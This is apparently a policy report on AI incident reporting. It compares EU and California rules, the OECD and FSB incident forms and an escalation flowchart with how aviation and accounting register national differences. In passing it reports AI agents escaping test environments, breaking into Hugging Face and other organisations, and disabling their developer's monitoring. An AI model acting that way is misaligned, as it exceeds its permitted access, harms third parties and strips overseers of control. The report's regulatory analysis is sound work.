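The European definition leaves partly open whether it covers incidents outside Europe, such as the Medicare breach in Australia. Only the clause on fundamental rights refers to Union law, and the other three harms aren't expressly limited to Europe. If an agent had destroyed Australian medical equipment, its developer might have had to file a report in Brussels. Reading non-public statistics, however, doesn't seem to fit any of the four harms.

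### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It was the first major AI developer to ask for changes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents in which a model could both get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

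That wording would have changed the results for several of the five incidents. It requires no injury and no minimum damage, so it would probably cover Hugging Face, the organisations that Anthropic's models breached, and the Medicare portal. DseWiki is doubtful, since anyone could read the notes and the site holds little confidential information. Whether the wording would cover RubyGems depends on whose account is right.

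The definition still has two large gaps. It requires both elements, so an agent that wiped a company's servers without reading anything might not meet it. It also covers only third parties, which excludes the agents that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring. The request, as reported, is mainly about monitoring. Unless the Legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect such an event under the new rule and have no duty to report it.

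Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports a suspicion that OpenAI's request would also protect its lead. Large companies can absorb the cost of extra monitoring more easily than their competitors. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The objection has some force against a monitoring rule but less against a wider reporting trigger, which costs little for a developer whose agents stay within their permitted environments.

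OpenAI's proposal would change SB 53 for one type of incident, but Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says it was too narrow to begin with. He told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted Wiener's broader original bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed before signing SB 53.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The Commission began with conversations in July and sent formal requests to more than 30 providers, including Chinese companies, in late August, a few weeks after it gained enforcement powers. It did not name the providers, but Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. Regnier confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to ABC Color, which also quoted him as saying that incident notifications must describe a company's proposed measures precisely and faithfully.

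The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the two summer incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, calls this an investigation, as do Fischer and Presta. That may overstate it, because the AI Office had found no breach so far, according to Stegmüller. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Its questions are still informative because they indicate which facts the first reports lacked. If the Commission published the questions without the answers, other governments could use them to draft a common form.

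On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions and announced an internal framework to speed up incident reporting, according to Euractiv. A faster internal process would have helped in the Medicare case, where the main failing was delay. But the company still decides what counts as an incident under such a framework.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, relying on older and more general laws rather than SB 53's reporting duty. The complaint, described in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and by letting agents access other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its testing is a public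 nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, one for each incident he cites, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. That is a fifth of the maximum a large developer could owe under SB 53 for failing to report one qualifying incident. The total could be far higher if a court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled.

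OpenAI denies that it has been careless. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since the attack, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

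OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls these "known incidents", while IBTimes UK cautions that they are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is hard to interpret, partly because none of the laws contains a rule for counting such incidents. DseWiki could count as one loss of control or as 3,103, one for each agent, and Hugging Face could count as one or about 700, so together they make either two incidents or about 3,800.

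The same ambiguity affects OpenAI's defence. Anthropic has disclosed break-ins at three organisations, and Google's model hacked three companies. OpenAI's 80 cases make it look far more reckless than its rivals, but it may have counted minor escapes that the others left out. Even if Pusateri is right that every laboratory has the same problem, OpenAI may have handled it worse, as Bonta claims. A court could order OpenAI to explain its 80 cases, but it would still have no comparable count from the other companies.

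## Two international incident forms, from the OECD and the Financial Stability Board

A regulator could compare OpenAI's 80 loss-of-control cases with another laboratory's only if both companies described their incidents in the same way. Two published international forms could help. The OECD's covers AI incidents, and the one from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, covers computer failures, cyberattacks and other operational incidents at banks and similar firms. Neither form sets a legal trigger or a deadline, so each government still decides which incidents companies must report and how soon.

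### The OECD's five terms

The OECD defined its vocabulary before it designed a form. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposed five terms that sort events by whether harm has happened and how bad it is or could be.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Could plausibly lead to an incident |
| Serious hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
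| Incident | Leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment |
| Serious incident | Leads to a death or to serious harm of the same kinds (disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible) |
| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

The OECD counts near misses as hazards. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), it gave them no separate category because experts couldn't reliably distinguish them from other harmless events.

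The OECD's definition of a serious incident follows a draft of the EU AI Act, but the two texts would treat some of the 2026 incidents differently. The OECD covers harm from the development of an AI system as well as from its use or malfunction, so it includes an attack by an unreleased model, while it is doubtful that the Act does. The OECD's clause on rights is narrower than the Act's because the violation must be serious. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejected a few applicants, the OECD's definition might make that only an ordinary incident.

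Perset and Aranda also count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. On that reading, the attack on Hugging Face was clearly an AI incident, since the agents compromised part of the company's infrastructure. Whether it was a serious incident depends on the jurisdiction, because the shared text lets each one define seriousness for itself.

### The 29 criteria

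Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) turned the definitions into a form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 candidate criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD website on product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory.

| Group | Number | What the criteria cover | Mandatory |
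|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title, description, AI's role, submitter, date, country, supporting material, system, developer or deployer | Title, description, AI's role, submitter, supporting material |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, wrongful or unintended use | Severity, type of harm |
| People and planet | 3 | Who was affected, effects on human rights, related OECD principles | None |
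| Economic context | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment | None |
| Data and input | 1 | Any link to the training data | None |
| AI model | 3 | Any link to the model, usage rights, interaction between several systems | None |
| Task and output | 2 | The system's task and its highest level of autonomy | None |
| Other information | 3 | Actions taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else | None |

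The date, the country, the name of the system and the name of its developer are all optional on the OECD form, because the OECD wants anyone to be able to submit a report, including users, campaign groups and people who were harmed. Someone defamed by a chatbot, for example, may not know which company built it. But if two reports of the same event contain only the mandatory fields, nobody can reliably match them.

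Countries can adapt the form. Perset and colleagues suggest that an authority might make more criteria mandatory, or issue extra guidelines for people with inside knowledge of causes and remedies. A regulator that collects reports from developers has good reason to require all four of the missing facts, because a developer normally knows them. The framework complements national reporting rules.

### The Hugging Face attack on the OECD form

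OpenAI could have completed the seven mandatory fields soon after it linked the attack to its agents on 20 July:

| Mandatory field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face |
| Description | Agents running two models, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment and compromised part of another company's infrastructure |
| AI's role | Direct cause |
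| Submitter | An OpenAI employee, from the organisation that developed the system |
| Supporting material | OpenAI's public statement, and later its technical report |
| Severity | Incident, or serious incident if the harm to property was serious |
| Type of harm | Economic or property |

The severity field would produce the least comparable answers, because OpenAI would have to choose between "incident" and "serious incident" without a common test, and a regulator in another country could reasonably disagree with its choice.

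The optional criteria would add useful facts, such as the date, the names of the models and the agents' level of autonomy. One criterion covers incidents in which several AI systems interact, which fits an attack by about 700 agents.

Even a report that answered all 29 criteria would omit some facts that regulators later needed. The form records when an incident first occurred but not when the developer discovered it. Without that date, nobody can check whether a report met New York's deadline. The form also has no field for whether a model had been released or which authorities the developer had already told. Hugging Face could have submitted its own report when it announced the attack on 16 July, but the form has no shared reference number to connect that report to OpenAI's.

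### The Financial Stability Board's form

The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) covers operational incidents, which are events in a firm's staff, processes, systems, buildings or suppliers that harm the firm and require a response. National authorities had written their reporting rules separately, so a bank operating in several countries had to describe the same failure in several ways. The FSB developed the form with authorities and firms over 18 months and tested it on different kinds of incident. The public consultation drew 16 responses, which broadly supported the form's aims, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2025).

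FIRE has 87 items in four parts, which cover the sender and recipients, the incident, its impact, and its cause and the lessons from it. The FSB classes 39 of the items as optional, including the time the incident occurred, the firm's own reference number for it, and the estimated financial loss.

A firm reports in up to three phases. The requirements grow with each phase because a firm knows little at first and should be dealing with the incident. The FSB's annex on the phases gives these totals:

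| Report | Essential items | Other items an authority may require |
|---|---|---|
| Initial, while the incident is open | 19 | 61 |
| Intermediate | 33 | 48 |
| Final | 48 | 34 |

The remaining items don't apply in that phase or are for authorities that forward a report. Thirteen of the 19 items in the initial report only identify the report, the firm, the recipient and a contact person. The other six are the phase, the status, a title, a description, the time of the report and a severity rating.

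The intermediate report adds the type of incident, how the firm discovered it, which rule made it reportable, the firm's response, and the services and users affected. The final report adds the time of detection, the causes, the lessons and planned remedies. Each report also gives the incident's status as open, resolved or closed. If a firm has already closed the incident when it first reports, that one report must meet the requirements for a final report. If the same failure happens again, the firm opens a new report and can link it to the old one.

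The annex has at least one flaw. Read literally, it requires every intermediate report to give a time of resolution, even if the incident is still open.

### The same attack in FIRE

Hugging Face isn't a bank, but the FSB designed FIRE flexibly enough for firms outside finance to use. The company's reports on the attack might have included these entries:

| Report | Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
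| Initial | Description | Intruders compromised part of the company's infrastructure |
| Initial | Severity | "Medium" or higher, if the company activated its crisis procedures |
| Intermediate | Type of incident | Compromise, and also data breach if the intruders obtained protected data |
| Final | Time of detection | No later than 16 July |
| Final | Cause | A malicious act is the nearest fit |
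| Final | Origin | External, with OpenAI named in an optional field |

FIRE separates what happened from what caused it. Many existing forms mix the two, for example by listing "phishing" as a type of incident when it is a method that can lead to a data breach. With FIRE, Hugging Face could have reported a compromise at once and added the cause after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

The Financial Stability Board's severity scale measures how far up the organisation the response went. An incident is "medium" when the firm activates its crisis arrangements and "high" when its most senior crisis team takes over. This is easy to apply, but a firm that reacts calmly to an attack will rate it lower than one that panics. The OECD's scale avoids that problem because it is based on the harm, although its thresholds are vague.

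FIRE works better for a victim than for an AI developer. Its questions about disrupted services and affected users concern the reporting firm, but OpenAI's agents harmed another company. None of its 87 items is for the name or version of an AI model. Hugging Face might also give the cause of the break-in as a malicious act, while OpenAI might give it as a failure of systems and processes. An authority that counted causes across both reports would then record two causes for one event.

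FIRE handles multiple recipients much better than the OECD form. A developer could meet the two states' different deadlines by sending New York an initial report on day 3 and California one on day 15 that lists New York as an earlier recipient. Once both states were at the same reporting phase, one update would be enough for both, and each state could see that the other had received it.

Another item records the kind of rule that made the incident reportable to each recipient, with space for an explanation. The FSB's example is an estimated loss above $1 million for "Authority X". If that space included the statutory clause, readers could see why the report was due to each recipient, which would come close to the reconciliation that a common baseline needs for incidents. However, both this item and the reference number that would prevent double counting are optional in the initial report.

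### How much an authority may change

An authority that wants to align fully with FIRE must include every essential item, require at least the minimum for each phase, use compatible data types, choose from the standard lists of answers, and add no items of its own. The FSB excludes extra items because they would bring back the local differences that the form was meant to remove. An authority can adopt only part of FIRE, but the FSB warns that it would then lose some of the benefit.

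The OECD form has a looser minimum and no maximum. Authorities may make any criterion mandatory and request any other information, so a form based on the OECD's could be twice as long.

Authorities that fully align with FIRE can still differ considerably in what they require. One might require only the 48 essential items in a final report, while another also requires the 34 optional ones. Authorities can also issue guidance on what firms should write in the free-text fields, which lets them make local requests without formally adding an item.

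Neither form requires an authority to publish what it left out or changed. Publication isn't among the FSB's five conditions. A FIRE report contains a version number and an optional tag for local wording, such as "BoE" for labels customised by the Bank of England, but the tag doesn't show which items the authority dropped. Perset and colleagues expect countries to report differently and think studying the differences will help policymakers understand how incidents are seen in different places. Without a register, researchers would first have to find those differences by comparing national forms.

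An authority could publish such a register for FIRE on a single page, because the items already have fixed names. It would only have to mark each optional item as required or not, list any essential items it had dropped, and attach its guidance on the free-text fields.

### Who uses the forms

Adoption of both forms is voluntary, and it is unclear how widely they are used. The OECD planned to use its own framework in the AI Incidents Monitor, a public website that collects incidents from the news. People would submit reports in the new format, and the OECD would label news stories using the same criteria. In April 2026, Gomez and colleagues still described the monitor as drawing on more than 150,000 news articles a day and no structured reports from developers. The monitor favours English-language outlets and may record a story as a separate event if it appears more than four days after the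 first story about the same incident.

FIRE takes effect only if an authority writes it into its rules or announces that it accepts reports in that format. *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), a summary from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, describes a training spreadsheet and a machine-readable version that should make adoption easier. It names no authority that has adopted FIRE. The FSB plans a workshop around 2027 for authorities and firms to compare their experience and decide whether the form needs revising.

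Firms can benefit from FIRE before authorities adopt it. A bank could map the reporting rules of ten countries to FIRE's items once and then use the items to translate between those rules. It could also require its suppliers, by contract, to report incidents to it in this format. If one of them sold AI agents, the bank could get standard incident reports from an AI company before any regulator required them.

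### When an incident should go to other governments

An authority that has received a good report must still decide whether to involve other countries. Gomez and colleagues found no working criteria for that decision and proposed some. They drew on SB 53, the AI Act, the European Code of Practice and reporting systems in other industries, such as finance and nuclear safety. Their flowchart has eight questions:

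1. Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Is the system in scope? (The proposal excludes no sector, not even defence.)
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, have thieves taken a dangerous model's parameters without confirmed containment, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop or correct the system?
4. Is the incident part of a pattern with a shared cause?
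5. Has it caused harm at one of the top two levels of a five-level severity scale?
6. Does its spread across borders require a joint response?
7. Has it caused irreversible harm with consequences for other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a risk elsewhere?

A yes to the third, fifth, sixth or seventh question leads to international escalation. After a yes to the fourth, the assessor adds up the harm from all related incidents before continuing. A yes to the last leads only to an alert, which warns other countries without mobilising a response.

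For the Hugging Face attack, the outcome depends on the date. From 11 to 20 July, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible and could hardly have confirmed that it could stop them. The third question would therefore have led to escalation, but OpenAI, which was best placed to answer it, had no reason yet to ask it. Once OpenAI had contained the agents, the remaining questions would probably have led to an alert. The harm was far from the top of the scale, but the weakness that let agents out of a test could exist at other companies, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models suggest.

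The seventh question depends on how much of the harm is permanent. Gomez and colleagues measure this with a variable, *D*, from 0 (everything can be restored) to 1 (nothing can). They estimate it separately for four things: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring social conditions such as public trust. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for that step and for the two after it. They explain the effect on total damage with a formula:

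*I = (C × N × D) + C_r*

*C* is the cost for each affected person or organisation, *N* is their number, and *C_r* is the cost of reaching a new stable state. If an incident cost 1,000 organisations $50,000 each and a fifth of the damage was permanent, the first part would be $10 million.

In practice, the assessor would use only the worst plausible value of *D*, because the true value is rarely known at the start. This guards against dismissing an incident too early, but it could also lead to many minor incidents being reported to other countries. A copied file can never be recalled with certainty, so almost any data theft has a high worst-case *D*. The requirement that the harm affect other countries would have to filter out most of these cases.

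The evidence for the flowchart is modest, because the team that wrote it also tested it, on ten documented incidents and variations of them. The tests showed that some existing legal definitions, such as the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, are hard to apply under time pressure. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes for them before an incident occurs.

Unlike either form, their proposal would have every country apply the same escalation criteria and let countries differ only in their response. That is stricter than the OECD's approach to seriousness, and governments may resist it, particularly for military systems. The proposal also doesn't specify which institution would receive an escalated incident.

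The pattern question is the hardest to answer in practice because no developer can see incidents at other companies. Finding a shared cause requires knowing which models were involved, but Gomez and colleagues cite a finding that more than a third of recent incidents can't be traced to a known developer. Authorities would do little to fix this if they adopted the OECD form without making the developer's name mandatory.

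## Aviation and accounting: common rules with declared differences

Neither the OECD nor the FSB requires an authority to publish the changes it makes to a common form. Governments accepted such a duty for aviation in 1944, when they signed the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil flight. A country that departs from the shared aviation rules must declare how its own differ. In accounting, companies and their auditors declare which version of a shared text they followed, and regulators decide whether to accept that version.

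### Article 38 and the duty to notify

The Chicago Convention set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency whose Council adopts common rules in 19 annexes to the treaty. The rules include standards, which countries need to apply uniformly for international flights to be safe or regular, and recommended practices, for which uniformity is only desirable.

Article 38 allows a country to depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. The country doesn't need permission, but it must notify ICAO immediately. If the Council amends a standard and a country doesn't change its rules to match, the country has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to give notice or say what it plans to do. ICAO must then tell every other member, as the training company Sassofia (2026) explains. The annexes therefore work as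 a base definition, with a list of the deviations each country has notified.

Under ICAO's instructions, a country shouldn't report a procedure that is "essentially similar" to the one in the annex, even if the two aren't identical. It should categorise each difference it does report, and one category is for rules stricter than the standard. Stricter rules belong in the register because a foreign airline that met only the international standard would break them.

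Annex 15 also requires each country to publish its significant differences in its Aeronautical Information Publication, the official handbook of rules and facilities for pilots and airlines. This duty extends to recommended practices and some lesser procedures that Article 38 does not cover. ICAO makes airlines and other operators responsible for knowing the differences.

### One difference from adoption to publication

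ICAO changed its rules for airports in 2022, through Amendment 17 to Annex 14. Suppose that the amendment had widened the clear strip required beside a runway, and that one country has an old airport squeezed between a river and a railway. The real timetable, which ICAO uses as an example in its training material, would have applied to that country as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 March 2022 | The Council adopts the amendment |
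| 30 March | ICAO writes to every member |
| Before 18 July | A country may disapprove of the amendment |
| Before 3 October | Each country notifies its differences or its compliance |
| 3 November | The amendment applies |

The country's aviation authority compares the new text with its own rules and consults the airport. It doesn't object to the wider strip in general, so it doesn't register disapproval in July. ICAO treats disapproval and difference separately, so a country that accepts the amendment still has to report whether it complies.

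By October the authority enters the difference in ICAO's Electronic Filing of Differences system. The authority describes the narrower strip, classifies the rule as below the standard, gives the reason, and states when it expects to comply. It first enters a draft and then submits an official notification, following the procedure in ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024). ICAO uses the entries to generate an electronic supplement to the annex. The country also publishes the difference in its own handbook, in English, so that foreign airlines can plan their landings.

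On a literal reading of the treaty, notice would have been due by 6 May, 60 days after adoption, but ICAO's timetable allowed 210 days. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 44 to Annex 15* (2025) allowed 208. The longer period is more realistic for a government that has to consult several bodies, but it shows that a routine letter can replace a deadline set in a founding treaty.

ICAO published the supplements much more slowly when it printed them on paper. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a 2013 paper by its Council, reported that in some instances a supplement appeared 22 months on average after an amendment began to apply, with a range of 8 to 45 months. With the average delay, airlines would have found the narrow runway strip in the supplement in September 2024, or in August 2026 with the longest. The Council thought such delays had probably discouraged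 countries from filing on time.

ICAO started to replace paper supplements with electronic ones in 2011. It loaded compliance data from 153 countries into the new system and asked the countries to check it, according to ICAO's training slides. The first electronic supplements contained only entries that countries had verified.

### What the audits found

ICAO audits how well countries oversee aviation safety. Its auditors work through a fixed list of questions, 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it satisfies. The average for the 159 countries with recent results was 68.67 percent at the end of 2024. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* includes these figures on the handling of differences:

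| Finding, 2022–2024 | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Have an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO | Over 60% |
| Have difficulty identifying and publishing significant differences in their own handbooks | 80% |
| Used the electronic filing system | 43% |

Notification of differences from ICAO standards has improved. ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019) cited an earlier audit finding that more than 70 percent of countries had no effective system for it. ICAO describes the gain over the previous three years as slight, so most of the improvement probably came before then.

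These percentages measure procedures, not how many notices are missing. A country can overlook a difference despite having a good procedure, or report everything important without one. No figure exists for unreported differences, because finding them would mean comparing each country's law with every annex.

The Council's 2013 paper gave several reasons why countries don't file differences. ICAO's documents did not define a "difference" or a "significant difference" consistently. Amendments came quickly, and some countries had to translate them before comparing them with national law. Newer standards that specified a result instead of a method were harder to compare with a national rule. Fifty-two percent of audited countries had no formal training programme for the staff involved, and some governments had more urgent priorities than aviation.

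Even countries with plenty of resources find it hard to file differences when several ministries share the subject. In 2025, 15 European countries held a workshop on reporting differences from Annex 9, which covers border formalities such as customs and immigration, and discussed how to keep evidence for ICAO's auditors (ECAC, *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation*, 2025). AI incident rules would raise the same problem wherever an AI regulator, a cybersecurity agency and a health ministry share the duties.

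Countries that don't file their differences face little direct penalty, because an unsatisfactory answer to one of 790 audit questions lowers a country's score by about 0.13 percentage points. A country that reports a rule below the international standard gives other countries a reason to refuse its certificates and licences, which Article 33 of the treaty otherwise requires them to recognise. If it doesn't report the rule, it may keep that recognition until an auditor notices.

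### Three ways to take up accounting standards

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body, issues accounting's common rules, the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). By 2008, about 100 countries required or allowed IFRS. A country can adopt the standards whole or with a carve-out, which removes or alters a passage. It can also pursue convergence, keeping its own standards while working with the IASB to narrow the differences.

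The United States chose to converge its accounting standards with the IASB's. The IASB and its American counterpart agreed to this in 2002 and 2006, but American companies continued to use US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP). Convergence doesn't produce a list of deviations, so readers who want to know what still differs have to compare two complete sets of standards.

The European Union has required its listed companies to use international accounting standards since their 2005 financial year, but it decides whether to endorse each standard. It endorsed IAS 39, on financial instruments, with a carve-out that gave companies more freedom to use hedge accounting. For example, a bank might buy a contract that pays out if interest rates fall, to offset losses on its deposits. Hedge accounting lets the bank record the gain and the loss in the same period, so that its profit doesn't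 swing.

In a simplified case, a bank has a profit of €300 million before it records a €40 million loss on such contracts. If only the European version lets it use hedge accounting for the deposits, it can offset the loss and report €300 million, whereas under the IASB's version it would report €260 million. Readers would loosely call either set of accounts "IFRS".

Few companies used the carve-out. The European Commission said that for the vast majority of European companies listed in the United States it had "no practical significance", and Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Lloyds said they did not use it. But because the carve-out existed, a reader could not assume that a European company had followed the IASB's text unless the company confirmed it.

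### Why auditors have to name the version

American officials ran into this problem when European companies began filing accounts under the new standards. In 2006, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, reviewed the annual reports of more than 100 foreign companies. The SEC's *Staff Observations in the Review of IFRS Financial Statements* (2007) found that the vast majority said they complied with a national or regional version of the standards. Most also said they complied with the IASB's version, but the vast majority of auditors gave an opinion only on the national or regional version.

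SEC commissioner Paul Atkins had given a less favourable account a few months earlier. According to Hamilton (2007), a lawyer who wrote about his speech, Atkins said that the accounts followed the standards as the IASB had issued them in only 40 or so cases. That is fewer than half of the more than 100 cases, so Atkins may have applied a stricter test than the staff did. He worried that each country would end up with its own version of the standards, which would bring back the old variety of national accounting systems.

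The SEC responded with *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008), which let a company skip the reconciliation to US GAAP only if its notes stated "unreservedly and explicitly" that it complied with IFRS as issued by the IASB. Its auditor had to confirm this without qualification. The company could also state that it complied with a local version of IFRS.

European securities regulators considered the auditor's extra sentence unnecessary, because an auditor who found a departure from the IASB's text would have to qualify its opinion anyway. The SEC kept the requirement, which seems the better decision. Many auditors had confirmed only the local version, so without the sentence a reader could not tell whether an auditor had checked the IASB's text and found no problem or had never checked it.

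### A reconciliation to American rules

Before the change, every foreign company that filed annual accounts with the SEC on the usual form had to use US GAAP or reconcile its accounts to it. To reconcile them, a company explained the differences in words and adjusted its net income and the main lines of its balance sheet. It also adjusted its cash flows, unless it followed the international standard on cash flows.

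Suppose a European manufacturer had a net income of €500 million in 2006 under international standards, and its accounts differed from US GAAP on two points. It spent €60 million developing a new engine, recorded it as an asset and charged a fifth of it, €12 million, against that year's income. Under US GAAP, it had to charge the whole €60 million at once. At the end of the year, it raised the value of a factory by €20 million to reverse an earlier write-down, and US GAAP didn't allow such reversals. It paid tax at 25 percent and had no differences carried over from earlier years.

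| € million | Net income | Shareholders' equity |
|---|---|---|
| International standards | 500 | 3,000 |
| Engine development: 60 charged instead of 12 | −48 | −48 |
| Increase in the factory's value removed | −20 | −20 |
| Tax on the two adjustments | +17 | +17 |
| US GAAP | 449 | 2,949 |

An investor comparing this company with an American rival would use €449 million, about 10 percent less than the figure in the main accounts, and would know why the two figures differed.

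The engine adjustment reverses the next year. The company charges another €12 million under international standards and nothing under US GAAP, so its pre-tax income is €12 million higher under US GAAP. A reconciliation must therefore track earlier years. The SEC noted that some differences would remain even if the two sets of standards became identical. Old mergers, for example, would stay in the accounts under the rules that applied when they took place.

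### Why the SEC dropped the requirement

In 2007 the SEC decided to stop requiring reconciliations from foreign companies that used the full text of the IASB's standards, starting with financial years ending after 15 November 2007. Deloitte counted 1,058 foreign companies registered with the SEC at the end of that year, about 100 of which used international standards.

The SEC mainly wanted to encourage the use of one set of standards worldwide. It didn't claim that international and American standards already matched, and it refused to make the change depend on a particular degree of convergence. It gave more weight to whether the IASB had a sound process and whether its standards produced accounts that investors could understand. SEC staff had also found that problems seemed no more common or serious in accounts under international standards than in those under American ones.

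Reciprocity was another reason. The European Union had exempted US GAAP accounts from reconciliation to international standards, according to IAS Plus' *SEC Commissioner discusses IFRS-US GAAP reconciliation* (2007), and Atkins thought a new European requirement would damage efforts at mutual recognition. In a May 2007 speech published by the SEC, he also argued that reconciliation was an additional cost for foreign companies.

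Many commenters wanted the SEC to go further and accept any local version of the standards, either outright or if the company reconciled it to the IASB's text. The second proposal was in effect a common reporting baseline, but the SEC rejected it because it would do less to promote a single set of standards.

For a two-year transition period, the SEC let European companies that had already used the IAS 39 carve-out in their SEC filings reconcile to the IASB's text instead of to US GAAP. After that, companies that kept using the carve-out had to reconcile to US GAAP again. The SEC never exempted companies that used other national standards from this reconciliation. It therefore remained a requirement for companies that departed from the IASB's text or did not confirm that they complied with it.

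### How useful were the reconciliations?

The SEC's proposal drew about 125 letters, with conflicting evidence on this question. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, and the investment firm Maverick Capital said reconciliations revealed items they would otherwise have missed. Some commenters cited large differences in net income as proof that the two sets of standards were still far apart. Others said preparing a reconciliation helped auditors catch mistakes in the original accounts.

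Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and the Corporate Reporting Users' Forum, a group of people who use company accounts, did not find the reconciliations very useful for evaluating accounts under international standards. Gregory Jonas of the credit-rating agency Moody's said that its analysts did not use reconciliations and mostly worked outside the United States, according to Compliance Week. Novartis and Nokia said that analysts rarely asked about theirs, though analysts have little reason to ask about a figure they can read in a filing.

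These letters are testimony, not measurement, and many of the writers had a stake in the result. Still, the letters suggest that the value depended on the reader's purpose. A bank's analyst who already understood international standards gained little from seeing the American figure. For someone looking for errors, the value was in the work of explaining each difference, even if nobody used the final total. Regulators comparing AI developers' compute figures would also be looking for errors.

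### The base text, the register and the cost of silence

Both systems limit how often the common rules change. ICAO's policy is to amend each annex at most once per calendar year, which still allows up to 19 amendments a year across its 19 annexes. The IASB announced in July 2006 that companies wouldn't have to apply new standards before January 2009, which gave those that had just switched to its standards a settled text to work with. The CFA Institute objected that the pause delayed improvements. Companies could still adopt many new standards early, so two companies could comply in the same year while using different versions of a rule. A baseline for AI reporting would need to record which version of a rule was used, as well as the jurisdiction.

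When the base text changes, someone also has to check whether the differences countries have already declared are still accurate. ICAO's filing system now shows each country which provisions are new and which need refiling because of an amendment. Without this check, a register could list a country's difference from wording that no longer exists.

ICAO collects and monitors countries' notices of differences and publishes the supplements that list them. Accounting has no single register. Each company's notes and auditor's report identify the version of the standards it used. A committee linked to the IASB interprets unclear standards, and securities regulators share a database of their decisions on applying the standards to avoid contradicting one another.

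The body that maintains common rules needs funding and some independence from those who use them. In 2006, fewer than 200 companies and organisations were financing the IASB through a mostly voluntary scheme, and its trustees were planning a broader one. Atkins, who had argued for ending reconciliation and is now the SEC's chair, has warned that the SEC may review the exemption if the IASB does not receive "full, stable funding", according to IPE, a magazine for institutional investors.

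The SEC's rule puts the burden on the company, which must reconcile its accounts unless it states that they follow the IASB's text. Aviation relies mainly on audits held years apart, and many countries still have no effective system for reporting differences. The comparison is imperfect because the SEC can refuse a company's filing, while ICAO has no similar power over a government. It still suggests that an AI register should not treat an empty entry as agreement with the base definition. Each jurisdiction could be required to list its deviations or state that it has none, as countries already do in ICAO's filing system. The register would mark a jurisdiction's position as unknown until it answered.

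### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aviation and accounting have had decades to develop ways of measuring what their rules describe. Two competent surveyors measuring the strip beside a runway will get nearly the same width. A company's accounts start from invoices, bank records and payrolls that an outside auditor can inspect. By contrast, the European guidelines allow an AI developer to report an estimate of its compute with a 30 percent margin of error, and no independent technical method exists to check the figure.

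With an error of that size, the manufacturer's €500 million could be anywhere from €350 million to €650 million, and the €51 million total adjustment would be much smaller than that uncertainty. The reconciliation would still explain why two regulators received different totals from the same records, but it wouldn't show that either total was accurate. For AI compute, a shared base definition would also need rules on which records developers keep and who may inspect them.

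Accounting also has a method for subjects that have no agreed measure yet. When the IASB had no full standard on insurance contracts, it generally let companies continue with their home country's rules, banned some inconsistent practices and required extra disclosure. SEC staff found substantial variation in how companies accounted for insurance, so the figures were not comparable, but readers knew which matters the common rules did not cover. An AI baseline could treat compute for synthetic data the same way, by requiring developers to report the amount separately and describe their method until governments agree on whether to count it.

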